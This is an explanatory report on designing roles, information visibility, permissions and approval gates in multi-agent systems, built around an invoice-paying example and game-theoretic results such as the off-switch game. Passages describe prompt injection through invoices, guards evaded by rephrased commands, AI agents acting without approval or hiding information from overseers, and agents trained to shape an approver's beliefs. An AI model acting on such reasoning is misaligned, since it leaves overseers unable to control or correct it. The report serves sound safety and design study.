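# Designing roles, information visibility and permitted actions in multi-agent and human-AI systems

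## The four decisions a designer makes

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, or of AI agents and people, that work on a shared task. Its designer decides which jobs exist and who does them, what each participant can see, which actions each can take on which resources, and when an action may go ahead. These choices can make the system safe or unsafe even when the participants stay the same. For example, letting one agent edit one more file can create a way for money to leave a company's account.

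Current AI agents are built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Software sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, which are functions such as reading a file or sending an email. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. Hannah Moran of Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the software runs the tools, a designer can have each request checked, and refused if necessary, before it takes effect.

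### Roles, visibility, actions and timing

A role is a job in the system, with its duties and powers, and either a person or an AI agent can fill it. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Visibility is what a participant can observe of the task, the data, the rules and the other participants. A permission is a rule that lets a given role take a given action on a given resource, sometimes only under a condition. Designers set timing through these conditions. A common example is the approval gate, which holds an action until another participant, often a person, allows it.

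Other writers divide the subject in nearly the same way. Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce a permission system to what the agent can touch and when it must ask for permission. These are the decisions about resources and timing. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), a proposal for mapping economic institutions that artificial agents could use, describes each institution by its positions, who holds them, what information each holder receives, and who can start, block or complete a step. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) includes permitted actions and visible information, and adds how the system settles conflicts and what happens after a violation.

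### A system that pays invoices

For example, a company might use three AI agents and one employee to pay its suppliers. A reader agent opens incoming mail and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account from each invoice. A preparer agent drafts a payment from those details. A payer agent holds the bank credential and sends the money. The employee, a finance officer, approves payments above $5,000. The company is the principal of all three agents.

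A fraudster emails a $12,000 invoice that looks like a regular supplier's, except that the account number is the fraudster's own. The reader copies the details and the preparer drafts the payment, both accurately, and the draft goes to the officer for approval. The officer's decision may then depend on visibility alone. If the approval screen shows only a name and an amount, the officer sees a familiar supplier and will probably approve. If the screen also shows the account that the company paid last time, the officer has a reason to call the supplier.

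If the company merges the reader and the payer to save money, text from strangers goes straight to the agent that holds the bank credential. An invoice can contain an instruction to the agent, such as to pay the bill at once, and language models sometimes follow such instructions (an attack called prompt injection). With separate roles, a reader that follows the instruction can pass on a false record but has no tool that moves money. The separation loses much of its value if the reader forwards the whole email, because the payer then reads the same instruction.

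Permissions can stop the forged invoice even when it fools everybody. If the company lets the payer send money only to accounts on a register of confirmed suppliers, a transfer to the fraudster's account will fail. It may also seem sensible and convenient to let the reader update the register whenever a supplier writes in with new bank details, but the fraudster could then use one email to add an account and a second to send the invoice. A reviewer who checked only the payer's permissions would miss this danger, because it comes from the reader's permission to edit a file. The security principle of least privilege, which is to give each participant only the access its current task needs, would count against granting that permission.

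Timing matters most where the register is missing. The fraudster can split the $12,000 into three invoices of $4,000, none of which reaches the officer. If the gate counts each supplier's total for the month, the second invoice brings the total to $8,000 and has to wait, but the first $4,000 has already gone. The order of steps can also allow fraud. If the preparer can still edit a draft after approval, the payer may send a different payment from the one the officer approved. Freezing the draft at approval prevents this.

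### The same system as a game

A partially observable stochastic game is the standard mathematical description of several participants who act over time, each with an incomplete view. "Game" here means only that the outcome depends on everyone's choices. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) itemises the parts, and the invoice system supplies an example of each:

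- The participants, numbered 1 to *n*: the three agents and the officer. The fraudster can be a further participant or a part of the environment.
- The states. One state is a full description of a moment, with the unread mail, the register, the drafts, the approvals and the bank balance.
- A set of actions *A*ᵢ for each participant *i*. The officer can approve or reject a draft, for example.
- A transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions.
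- A set of possible observations for each participant, with a function *O*ᵢ that gives the probability of each observation.
- A payoff for each participant, which depends on the states and the actions.

In each round, every participant receives an observation and chooses an action. The transition function then produces a new state, and new observations follow. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of that field, describes a participant's behaviour as a policy, which gives the probability of each action based on the participant's history of observations and actions. The survey also notes that the environment determines what an observation contains, such as whether it includes the other participants' actions. In a software system, the designer writes much of the environment and so largely chooses *O*ᵢ.

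To this game the designer adds an assignment of participants to roles and a permission function *G*. The function takes a role and a history and returns the set of actions that the role may take at that point. The history has to be the system's own log, because no single participant has seen everything that matters. For the payer, with the register in place, the function works like this:

> *G*(payer, log) contains "send draft *d*" exactly when the account in *d* is on the register and either the amount is at most $5,000 or the log contains the officer's approval of the current version of *d*.

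The designer sets the roles through the assignment and visibility through the observation functions. The actions that *G* can return for a role define that role's powers over resources, and changes in *G*'s output as the log grows define the timing.

Functions of this kind have precedents. *I Would If I Could* (2026), a study of what happens when agents gain or lose actions, describes "atomic social laws", each of which uses a logical formula to state when a given agent may take a given action. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a deployed simulated society of language-model agents. At each agent's every decision, the platform computes the set of actions that pass four checks in the current state. Other agents act between those decisions, so the state an agent meets generally differs from the one it planned for. With invoices, similarly, a supplier's monthly total can rise while the preparer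 is still drafting, so a check made at that stage may be out of date when the payer sends the money.

### Stated rules and guards

The function *G* has no effect until the designer implements it, either as a stated rule or as a guard. A stated rule is an instruction in the payer's prompt, such as "Do not send more than $5,000 without approval," which the designer trusts the agent to follow. A guard is software outside the model that checks an action and can block it before it takes effect. In the game, a stated rule changes what the agent observes, and perhaps its policy as a result, but every action remains available. A guard changes the transitions, so a forbidden request is logged but moves no money.

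According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the software enforces permission rules, while instructions in the prompt only influence what the model tries to do. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first match, so a broad denial overrides a narrower allowance. Ask rules require approval before the action can proceed. Denying a whole tool by name removes it from the model's context, so the model never sees it, whereas denying particular commands leaves the tool visible and blocks matching requests.

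A designer can combine several safeguards. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same software, lets developers add their own checks that run before the permission rules. Such a check can refuse a request, but its approval does not bypass a deny or ask rule.

Guards can also fail, because they block only what their designer thought to describe. A Claude Code rule against commands that begin with "git push", which publishes code, misses the same command in a slightly different form, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. A sandbox, which the operating system enforces, is a firmer limit. According to the University of Vermont's IT guide, the sandbox applies no matter what a command attempts, but it covers only shell commands and the processes they start, not the agent's built-in tool for reading files. The invoice system's guard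 has the same weakness when it checks each payment against $5,000 and lets three payments of $4,000 through.

Stated rules fail when an agent ignores them. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, an early paper on the problem, describes a warehouse whose designer gives the agents rules of conduct. The rules work well until another designer brings in an agent built to maximise its own performance regardless of them. The paper proposes having some of the reliable agents punish offenders. Punishment is weaker than a guard because it deters only an agent that foresees the penalty and has something to lose from it.

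Anyone who measures safety therefore needs to count attempted violations, in which an agent tries a forbidden action, separately from realised violations, in which the action takes effect. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) uses this distinction to compare prompts with guards.

### What it means for the whole system to be safe

A safety property is a statement that some bad outcome never happens, or happens with at most a given probability. One example is "No money goes to an account outside the register." Another is "The company pays at most one forged invoice in a thousand." The second is probably closer to what the company cares about, but no guard can check it directly because the log does not record which invoices are forged. Designers often have to enforce a property they can check instead of the one they want.

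The property belongs to the system as a whole. If a company without a register receives a forged invoice for $4,800, the reader transcribes it faithfully, the preparer drafts a payment that matches the record, and the payer sends it because the draft is valid and below the threshold. The company loses the money even though every agent did its job.

Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, make the idea exact for participants who all act once, at the same time. Their game has a set of prohibited outcomes, and a law is a set of banned actions. They call a law useful if no prohibited outcome can occur when everyone obeys, a term they take from Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995). A law is useful exactly when every prohibited outcome includes at least one banned action. In their example, three factories must each dump waste into a river once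 every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. Giving each factory its own day takes six bans, but three are enough if factory *a* is banned from dumping on day one, *b* on day two and *c* on day three.

The same reasoning applies to the invoice system, even though its actions happen in steps rather than all at once. A fraudulent payment needs a record, a draft and a transfer, so blocking any one of them on every route to the fraudster's account prevents the loss. Shi and Naumov prove that finding the smallest set of bans is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, though approximations exist. The smallest set matters because a law that bans everything is also useful in their sense. It prevents fraudulent payments, but it blocks legitimate ones too.

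Their definition includes the condition "when everyone obeys", so it matters whether rules are only stated or enforced by guards. If the bans are only stated, the safety property holds for policies that obey them but may fail for others. If a guard blocks every banned action, the property holds for all policies, including those of an agent that has misread its instructions or been deceived by a fraudster. This guarantee still assumes that the guard works and that the designer has described the routes correctly.

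### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and coded 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems in a common format. The rules varied enormously, so Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, classified them by matching a type of rule to each of the seven working parts of a game.

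| Rule type | What it settles | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which positions exist and how many participants hold each | One reader, one preparer, one payer, one finance officer |
| Boundary | How participants enter or leave a position | Only the IT department can put a different model in the payer's place |
| Choice | Which actions belong to a position | The preparer can draft payments but cannot send them |
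| Aggregation | How separate decisions combine into an outcome | Above $5,000, money moves only if the preparer drafts and the officer approves |
| Information | Who can communicate with whom, and what they must, may or must not share | The reader passes on the name, amount and account, never the full email |
| Payoff | How benefits and costs fall on positions | The officer's appraisal counts fraud losses as well as invoices cleared |
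| Scope | Which outcomes participants can affect | The payer can draw on the supplier account but not on payroll |

Position and boundary rules determine roles, information rules determine visibility, and choice and scope rules determine actions and resources. Timing has no rule type of its own, but Ostrom's choice rules often specify when someone may harvest, and an approval gate works as an aggregation rule. Payoffs fall outside the four decisions but can undermine them. For example, an officer appraised only on speed has little reason to make that phone call.

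Two of Ostrom's findings matter to anyone who wants to copy a design that worked elsewhere. Her team recorded 27 boundary rules and 112 choice rules, and the rules varied so much from site to site that she gave up looking for specific ones that went with success. The rules she studied were also shared understandings backed by sanctions, and because a fisher could break them, they were closer to stated rules than to guards.

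Montes, Osman and Sierra (2023), in *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, turned part of this scheme into software. Their program uses boundary rules to find who takes part, position rules to assign roles, choice rules to list each role's actions and control rules to determine the consequences of those actions. From these it builds a game tree, which an analyst can solve. In one of Ostrom's examples, two fishers compete for two spots and may fight. Under the default rules, the analysis predicts violence about half the time. A rule that the first to arrive keeps the spot removes the violence but leaves a race for the better spot. A rule that lets a randomly chosen fisher announce a spot in advance ends the race too. The fishers and their strengths are the same in all three cases. The predictions assume that players reason as game theory describes,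 and the program does not yet handle information rules.

Computer scientists reached similar ideas through what they call electronic institutions, which let software agents from different makers trade or cooperate when nobody can inspect the agents' internal workings. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) models such an institution on a Spanish fish market. Agents take on roles such as buyer or auctioneer and meet in scenes, each with a protocol that fixes which role may send which message at which point. A network of scenes determines where an agent can go next, so that a buyer registers before bidding and bids before paying. The environment has no control over how agents reason and "only filters the actions they attempt", so the whole institution is a guard in this report's terms.

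Their specification also includes a check that every role that can enter a scene has a way to leave it. This check is easy to forget when safety is the only aim. In a deliberately faulty auction, the auctioneer has no way to leave. The invoice system would have this fault if a payment could wait forever for an officer who had left the company.

Researchers in this tradition disagreed about whether agents should be able to break norms, the rules for what agents must, may or must not do. An institution can make a forbidden action impossible, or it can allow violations and deal with them afterwards. d'Inverno and colleagues report three arguments for breakable norms. Human law works that way, breaking a norm sometimes serves the common goal better than keeping it, and autonomy means little if an agent cannot disobey. But breakable norms require someone to detect violations and respond to them.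 The case for blocking in advance looks stronger for an action such as a bank transfer, which may be hard to reverse.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) describes how work on language-model agents has taken up both traditions. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) concludes that deploying such agents in an organisation means designing an institution as well as choosing a model and writing prompts.

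Different kinds of evidence show different things about how much any one decision matters in practice. Mathematical models can show what follows if the officer and the agents respond to incentives in an assumed way. Security guarantees establish only whether any behaviour by the reader could move money, provided the guard works as designed. Controlled experiments can test whether a particular model behaves differently under a different rule, ideally by holding the agents, their objectives and the task fixed and varying one rule, as *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) proposes. Studies of people at work can show whether a finance officer with forty drafts in the queue still notices a wrong account number. Records of deployed systems show which permissions companies actually grant and what has gone wrong, but rarely what would have happened under another design. Expert guidance is based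 on untested experience, but it is often the only evidence on risks that have yet to materialise.

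## What game theory shows about information and authority

Showing the finance officer one more account number could stop a forged invoice. A designer should show as much as possible to one person who decides alone, provided that reading takes no time or effort, but doing so can be a mistake when several participants react to one another. Game theory explains why these cases differ, and it gives some answers about authority, meaning who should have the final say when participants know different things.

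### When more information does harm

Adding noise to an observation, which theorists call garbling, never makes it more informative for a single decision-maker, a result that goes back to Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). An experiment is any observation whose outcome depends on the unknown state of the world. Blackwell calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, the decision-maker can achieve with the first any expected loss achievable with the second. Someone with the clear observation can always add the noise privately or ignore the observation, and so has at least as many options as someone with the noisy one.

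Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, explain that this reasoning fails with several players because the others also change their behaviour. Their example is two manufacturers of the same good. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. If both choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now let the second firm see the first firm's output before it chooses. The first firm makes 6 units, the second firm's best response is to make 3, and the price falls to 3. The first earns 18 and the second 9, so true and free information has left the second firm 7 worse off. Ignoring the information would not help, because making 4 units would now earn it only 8.

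The loss occurs because the first firm knows that the second will look. If the second firm looked in secret, the first would still make 4 units and nobody would lose. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, makes the point generally: players may put a negative value on free information, and relaxing the assumption of common knowledge can remove the problem. (A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

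Information can also make everyone worse off by destroying insurance. Suppose one of two farmers will lose their whole crop, and each is equally likely to be the one. The lucky farmer will have an income of 100 and the other 0. Each farmer's utility, a number for how good an outcome is, equals the square root of income. If they agree to share before learning who will lose, each gets 50 and a utility of 7.07. If someone announces the loser before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Each farmer's expected utility before the announcement is then 5 (half of 10 plus half of 0), even though the total crop is the same.

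Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In Hirshleifer's example, traders all hold the same claims to future corn and can only exchange them. A trader who alone learns next year's harvest can raise expected utility from 9.54 to 10.88 by speculating. If everyone learns it, prices adjust, nobody trades and expected utility stays at 9.54, so the community should pay nothing for the forecast. The conclusion changes if people can use the news to change what they produce, as farmers could if they learned before planting which field would flood. *The Two Faces of Information*, a more recent working paper, presents a model in which public information both helps people protect themselves and makes it harder for them to insure one another. A designer who wants participants to pool a risk therefore needs them to commit before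 any of them can see who will bear it.

These examples require some conflict of interest. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) describes a class of games in which every player gains from more information, including games where all players receive the same payoff. Even a company's own agents can fall outside this class, because an agent that follows a fraudster's instruction no longer shares the company's interests.

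Current agents also violate a more basic assumption of Blackwell's, that the decision-maker is Bayesian and so updates its beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) notes that in many leading models of how people actually update, including models of confirmation bias, more information can make a person worse off. Language models fail in a cruder way. They may obey an instruction hidden in what they read, so the payer may do better without the full email. Theory cannot predict the size of such effects, so experiments on visibility have to measure it.

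### The off-switch game

Approval gates raise the question of whether an AI has any reason to wait for a person's decision if it could bypass it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case. An AI has a plan and can carry it out at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off. The AI and the person each receive a payoff equal to the plan's value to the person if the plan goes ahead, and 0 otherwise. Only the person knows this value.

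Suppose the AI believes that its plan is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. The expected payoffs are:

- Acting at once: 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting for a person who never errs: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8.

Waiting gains 1.8 over acting, which is the expected harm the person prevents (0.3 × 6). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a person who never errs, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The AI doesn't need built-in respect for authority to have a reason to wait. It gets information about the plan's value from the person's answer, with no penalty for waiting, so Blackwell's result applies here too.

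People do err. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, good plans go ahead with probability 1 − *e* and bad ones with probability *e*. Waiting then yields

> 2.8(1 − *e*) − 1.8*e* = 2.8 − 4.6*e*,

which beats acting at once only while *e* is below about 0.39. The limit depends heavily on how sure the AI is. If it puts the chance of a good plan at 0.95, acting yields 3.5 and waiting yields 3.8 − 4.1*e*, so an error rate above about 7% is enough to make acting better. An AI that is certain of its plan gains nothing from waiting and loses whenever the person errs. Sometimes that is the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an AI that is certain and mistaken would reason in the same way.

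A designer could make the AI less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, this strengthened the incentive to wait. Beyond a point, however, it lowered the value the AI produced, and the loss was larger when the AI had more actions to choose from.

The AI gains from waiting only if the person's answer also depends on the plan. If an officer approves a random share *p* of plans without reading them, waiting yields *p* × 1.0, which is never more than acting at once. An officer who approves everything gives the AI no reason to wait, even though the approval gate remains. Studies of people supervising AI have tried to measure how often real approvers err.

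Later work tested the game's other assumptions. The original analysis assumes a particular formula for human error, in which people err less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the AI's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main result also requires that taking up the person's attention loses nothing of value. In the example, if asking loses more than 1.8 in value, the AI should act at once even when the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person's answer is the AI's only source of information in their game. With other sources, an AI might have reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

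For current agents, the most important assumption is that the agent and the person share a payoff. Training rewards an agent for something the developer can measure, so the agent may come to value something the person does not. Suppose an agent values every completed plan at +4, good or bad. Acting at once is then worth 4 to it, while waiting for a perfect judge is worth only 2.8. The game therefore gives a company little reason to rely on a stated rule such as "wait for approval." A guard avoids the problem by removing the option of acting at once.

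### When the AI knows something the person does not

In the original game the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side some private knowledge. In their main example, an AI helps a person delete files with a script that another agent wrote. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the script is a legacy or a modern one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the script has these payoffs:

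| | Legacy script | Modern script |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person refuses the script on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and agrees to it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy scripts at once and waits only with modern ones, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The person makes no mistakes in either case, but a person on version 1.0 who cannot tell a gain of 3 from a loss of 5 has to refuse both, so the AI can secure the gain only by running the script without asking.

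If the AI could tell the person which script it had, the AI could always wait, and the payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side knows everything relevant that the other side knows, that side can make every decision without lowering the payoff. The person is in that position when the AI can pass on everything it has seen.

Giving the person some, but not all, of the missing information can make an AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best plan is for the AI always to wait if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of script without asking, and the payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. The extra knowledge lets the pair avoid the worst case while running the script in all the others, but only if the AI acts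 alone on one type.

Limited communication can have the same effect. The following example adapts one from the paper. The AI sees which of three scripts it has, the person sees which of four machines they are using, and all twelve combinations are equally likely:

| | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Machine 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Machine 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
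| Machine 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

With no messages, the AI's best plan is always to wait. The person then agrees only on machine 4, and the expected payoff is 30/12 = 2.5. Now let the AI send one of two messages, say a red or a green light. The most valuable use of the lights is to separate scripts 1 and 2, which are each disastrous on the other's machine. No light is left for script 3, so the AI runs it without asking. This yields 39/12 = 3.25, against 38/12 for the best plan in which the AI always waits. With a third light the AI can identify every script, and it goes back to always waiting, for 43/12 = 3.58. (With the payoffs printed in the paper, acting alone on the third script only ties with a plan that always waits, so the numbers here differ slightly to break the tie.)

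A designer who wants an AI to defer therefore has reason to send the person the whole relevant record, since a short summary can leave the AI with good reason to act alone. Garber and colleagues show that such cases can arise, but not how often they do in practice. They assume a single round, shared payoffs, no penalty for using the person's attention and, for most results, a rational person who knows the AI's policy. The surprising effects persist when the person ignores what the AI's waiting might reveal, and better information can then even lower the payoff.

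The best plan is also optimal only under the payoffs in the table. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that these may leave out things people care about, such as keeping control. The table's payoffs are also accurate only if the AI reads its own evidence correctly, which a language model may not do. If the AI mistakes one type of script for the other with probability *q*, the plan of running apparent legacy scripts at once yields 1.75 − 2*q*. Always waiting still yields 1, so it is better once *q* exceeds 0.375.

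### Reasons to hide things from the person

An agent that has to wait for a person's decision can still influence what the person sees while deciding. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) examines whether an AI that fully shares the person's goals would ever hide something from them. In an assistance game, the person and the AI have the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. An action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world and give the person more information, in Blackwell's sense.

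Such an AI often has reason to reveal more, including its own failures. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the AI does best by switching logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI with no private information never needs to interfere if the person also plays optimally.

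They find three situations in which interference does help:

- The AI knows something it cannot say. A person chooses from a list of software versions, and only the AI knows which of them will work with the other programs on the machine. If it cannot send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list.
- The AI wants to learn what the person prefers. A person has to choose between two computers that both have good ordinary processors. The AI makes one look as if it specialised in graphics processors, because the choice will then reveal a preference that the AI needs for later decisions.
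- The person makes more mistakes with more information. One of two settings is better, by either 1 or 7, and the AI can show a full manual or a short summary that only names the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that people err more often when the options seem close in value. At one level of error in their model, the manual yields 3.86 on average and the summary 3.93.

Whether the shortened software list hides anything depends on what the person knows about the AI. Someone who knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one, while someone who doesn't know this only loses options. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI's policy as a whole hides nothing, provided the person understands it. That understanding is hard to achieve with current agents, because few users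 could state how a language model decides what to leave out of a summary, and the policy may change when the developer updates the model.

In one simulation, a person chose among five products, each with one quality that the person could see and another that the AI might be able to see. The AI could influence the choice only by hiding products. When the AI had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The best number of products to hide rose with how much the AI knew, but hiding too many lost the benefit of the person's own knowledge. When the person chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice itself.

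In the invoice system, a preparer that can remove items from the approval screen might spare the officer some clutter. But if a fraudster's instruction reaches the preparer, it could use the same permission to remove the warning that an account has changed. In theory, denying this permission may do little harm. Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI that can freely send messages to an optimally acting person never needs to hide anything to share what it knows. The preparer could therefore be allowed to add comments to the screen but not to delete anything from it. Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them, so permission to delete could still have some value in a busy office.

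### Drawing incentives as a diagram

The games so far have few moves and known payoffs. Designers of real systems seldom know the payoffs, but they often know which variables affect which others. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how much designers can learn from this knowledge alone by drawing a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one for each of its goals, and one for every other variable that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. An arrow into the decision, called an information link, means that the agent sees that variable before it decides.

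Four questions about a variable *X* then have graphical tests:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Would the agent gain by seeing *X*? (value of information) | *X* is not an effect of the decision. After adding an information link from *X*, an open path still connects *X* to a goal that the decision affects. |
| Would the agent's best decision change if *X* changed? (response incentive) | Delete the information links that fail the first test. Arrows still lead from *X* to the decision. |
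| Would the agent gain if it could set *X* directly? (value of control) | After the same deletions, arrows lead from *X* to a goal. |
| Would the agent gain by using its decision to influence *X*? (instrumental control incentive) | Arrows lead from the decision through *X* to a goal. |

A path is open if the agent can learn something about one end from knowing the other. Its arrows may point in either direction. The agent's decision and the other things it sees count as known, and a known variable in the middle of a path normally closes it. The exception is a variable that two of the path's arrows point into, which closes the path unless the agent knows that variable or one of its effects.

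The exception matters for the finance officer, whose goal is to avoid losses. The diagram has these arrows:

> invoice is forged → account on invoice ← supplier's usual account
>
> invoice is forged → company's loss ← officer's decision

Suppose the screen shows the account on the invoice. Arrows from the usual account and the forgery both point to that variable, so seeing it opens the path from the usual account to the forgery, and on to the loss. The officer can then gain by seeing the usual account as well. If the screen leaves out the account on the invoice, the path is closed, and adding the payment history has no value because the officer has nothing to compare the usual account with.

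For the preparer, suppose that its decision is how to describe each payment on the approval screen, and that its developer trains it to maximise the number of payments that go through:

> description → officer's belief → approval → payment → preparer's score

Arrows lead from the decision through the officer's belief to the goal, so the diagram allows a control incentive on that belief. The preparer may score higher by writing descriptions that reassure the officer. If the officer can see the supplier's usual account, the preparer may also gain by seeing it, because it could then identify which payments need the most reassurance.

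The developer can remove both incentives by making the score depend only on whether the description matches the invoice. Then no arrows lead from the officer's belief to the score, and a preparer that already sees the invoice gains nothing from the usual account. Everitt and colleagues propose a similar change for a system that recommends posts. If the system is rewarded for actual clicks, it may gain by shifting users' opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. Rewarding it instead for clicks predicted by a separate model removes this incentive, as long as the predictions reflect the users' original opinions.

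Their other example shows that a hidden variable may still influence a decision. A university's model predicts students' grades from their gender and high school. In the assumed diagram, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects the grade, while gender affects neither. The best predictor therefore ignores gender but responds to race through the school, even though race isn't an input. To remove the influence of race, the university has to withhold the high school from the model too.

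If the diagram has no suitable path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If it has one, some choice of numbers does, but perhaps not the numbers of the system at hand, and the diagram does not show how strong the incentive is. The tests cover one decision at a time, so the officer appears in the preparer's diagram as a fixed mechanism, although a real officer may grow suspicious. The tests also depend on a complete diagram, and a designer who forgets that the reader can edit the register of suppliers will leave out the most important arrow.

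Finally, the tests describe an agent that pursues the stated goal as well as possible. Developers usually train language models for many other purposes, and an instruction hidden in an invoice can give a model a new goal that is not in the diagram. Removing an incentive is therefore weaker protection than removing a permission. A payer with no reason to send money to a fraudster may still do so by mistake if its permissions allow it.

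## Calculating the effect of approvals and separated duties

A common reason to have someone else approve payments is that the payer may send money by mistake. Simple probability can estimate how many bad payments the approver will stop, and how many good ones. The estimate depends heavily on how often the payer and the approver are wrong about the same payment, and it fails if either has a reason to ignore a bad payment.

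### One approval or two

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two kinds of organisation whose members all make errors. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve it. Suppose that each of two reviewers passes a certain kind of invoice with probability *p*, independently of the other. Both pass it with probability *p* × *p*. Both reject it with probability (1 − *p*)², and otherwise at least one passes it. So the company pays the invoice with probability

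> *p*² if both must approve, and
>
> 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*² if either may approve.

If each reviewer passes a bad invoice with probability 0.1 and a good one with probability 0.9, the results are:

| Rule | Bad invoices paid | Good invoices paid |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 81% |
| Either of two may approve | 19% | 99% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 97.2% |

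The last row uses the formula 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Requiring two out of three reviewers to agree lowers both error rates compared with a single reviewer, but the company may have to pay for three reviews of an invoice. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied how large such committees should be and how many members should have to agree.

With these numbers, requiring both reviewers to approve instead of either one stops another 18% of the bad invoices and another 18% of the good ones, so the choice depends on which mistake loses more money overall. Suppose one invoice in 100 is forged, paying it loses $12,000, and wrongly rejecting a good invoice wastes $50 in staff time and late fees. The expected loss per invoice is then $10.61 if both must approve, $16.95 with one reviewer and $23.30 if either may approve. If a wrong rejection loses $200 because suppliers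 stop delivering, the order reverses, with expected losses of $38.82, $31.80 and $24.78 respectively.

Sometimes failing to act is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose two reviewers can freeze all payments if they see signs that a fraudster controls one of the agents. Each independently recognises a real attack with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. If a freeze needs both reviewers, 19% of attacks continue. If either can order one, only 1% do, but 19% of harmless cases lead to a freeze. A designer can sensibly require two approvals to send a large payment and only one to stop it.

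The formulas assume that reviewers stay equally careful when they know that someone else is checking too. If each relies on the other and passes 32% of bad invoices, two approvals let through about 10% (0.32²), the same as one careful reviewer. Reviewers may also reject far more good work than the table assumes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models frequently judge that correct code fails its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. If each reviewer passes 70% of good work, only 49% gets both approvals.

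### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Two reviewers who share a weakness will often pass the same bad invoice. Let *q* be the probability that each of them passes a bad one. The covariance of their errors is the probability that both err, minus *q*². Their correlation *r* is this covariance divided by *q*(1 − *q*). Rearranging gives

> probability that both pass a bad invoice = *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*).

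At *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The second approval stops 45% of the bad invoices that one reviewer would have passed, whereas an independent reviewer would have stopped 90%. If approval from either reviewer is enough, the same correlation lowers the share of bad invoices paid from 19% to 14.5%. At *r* = 1, the second reviewer has no effect, and both rules let through 10% of bad invoices.

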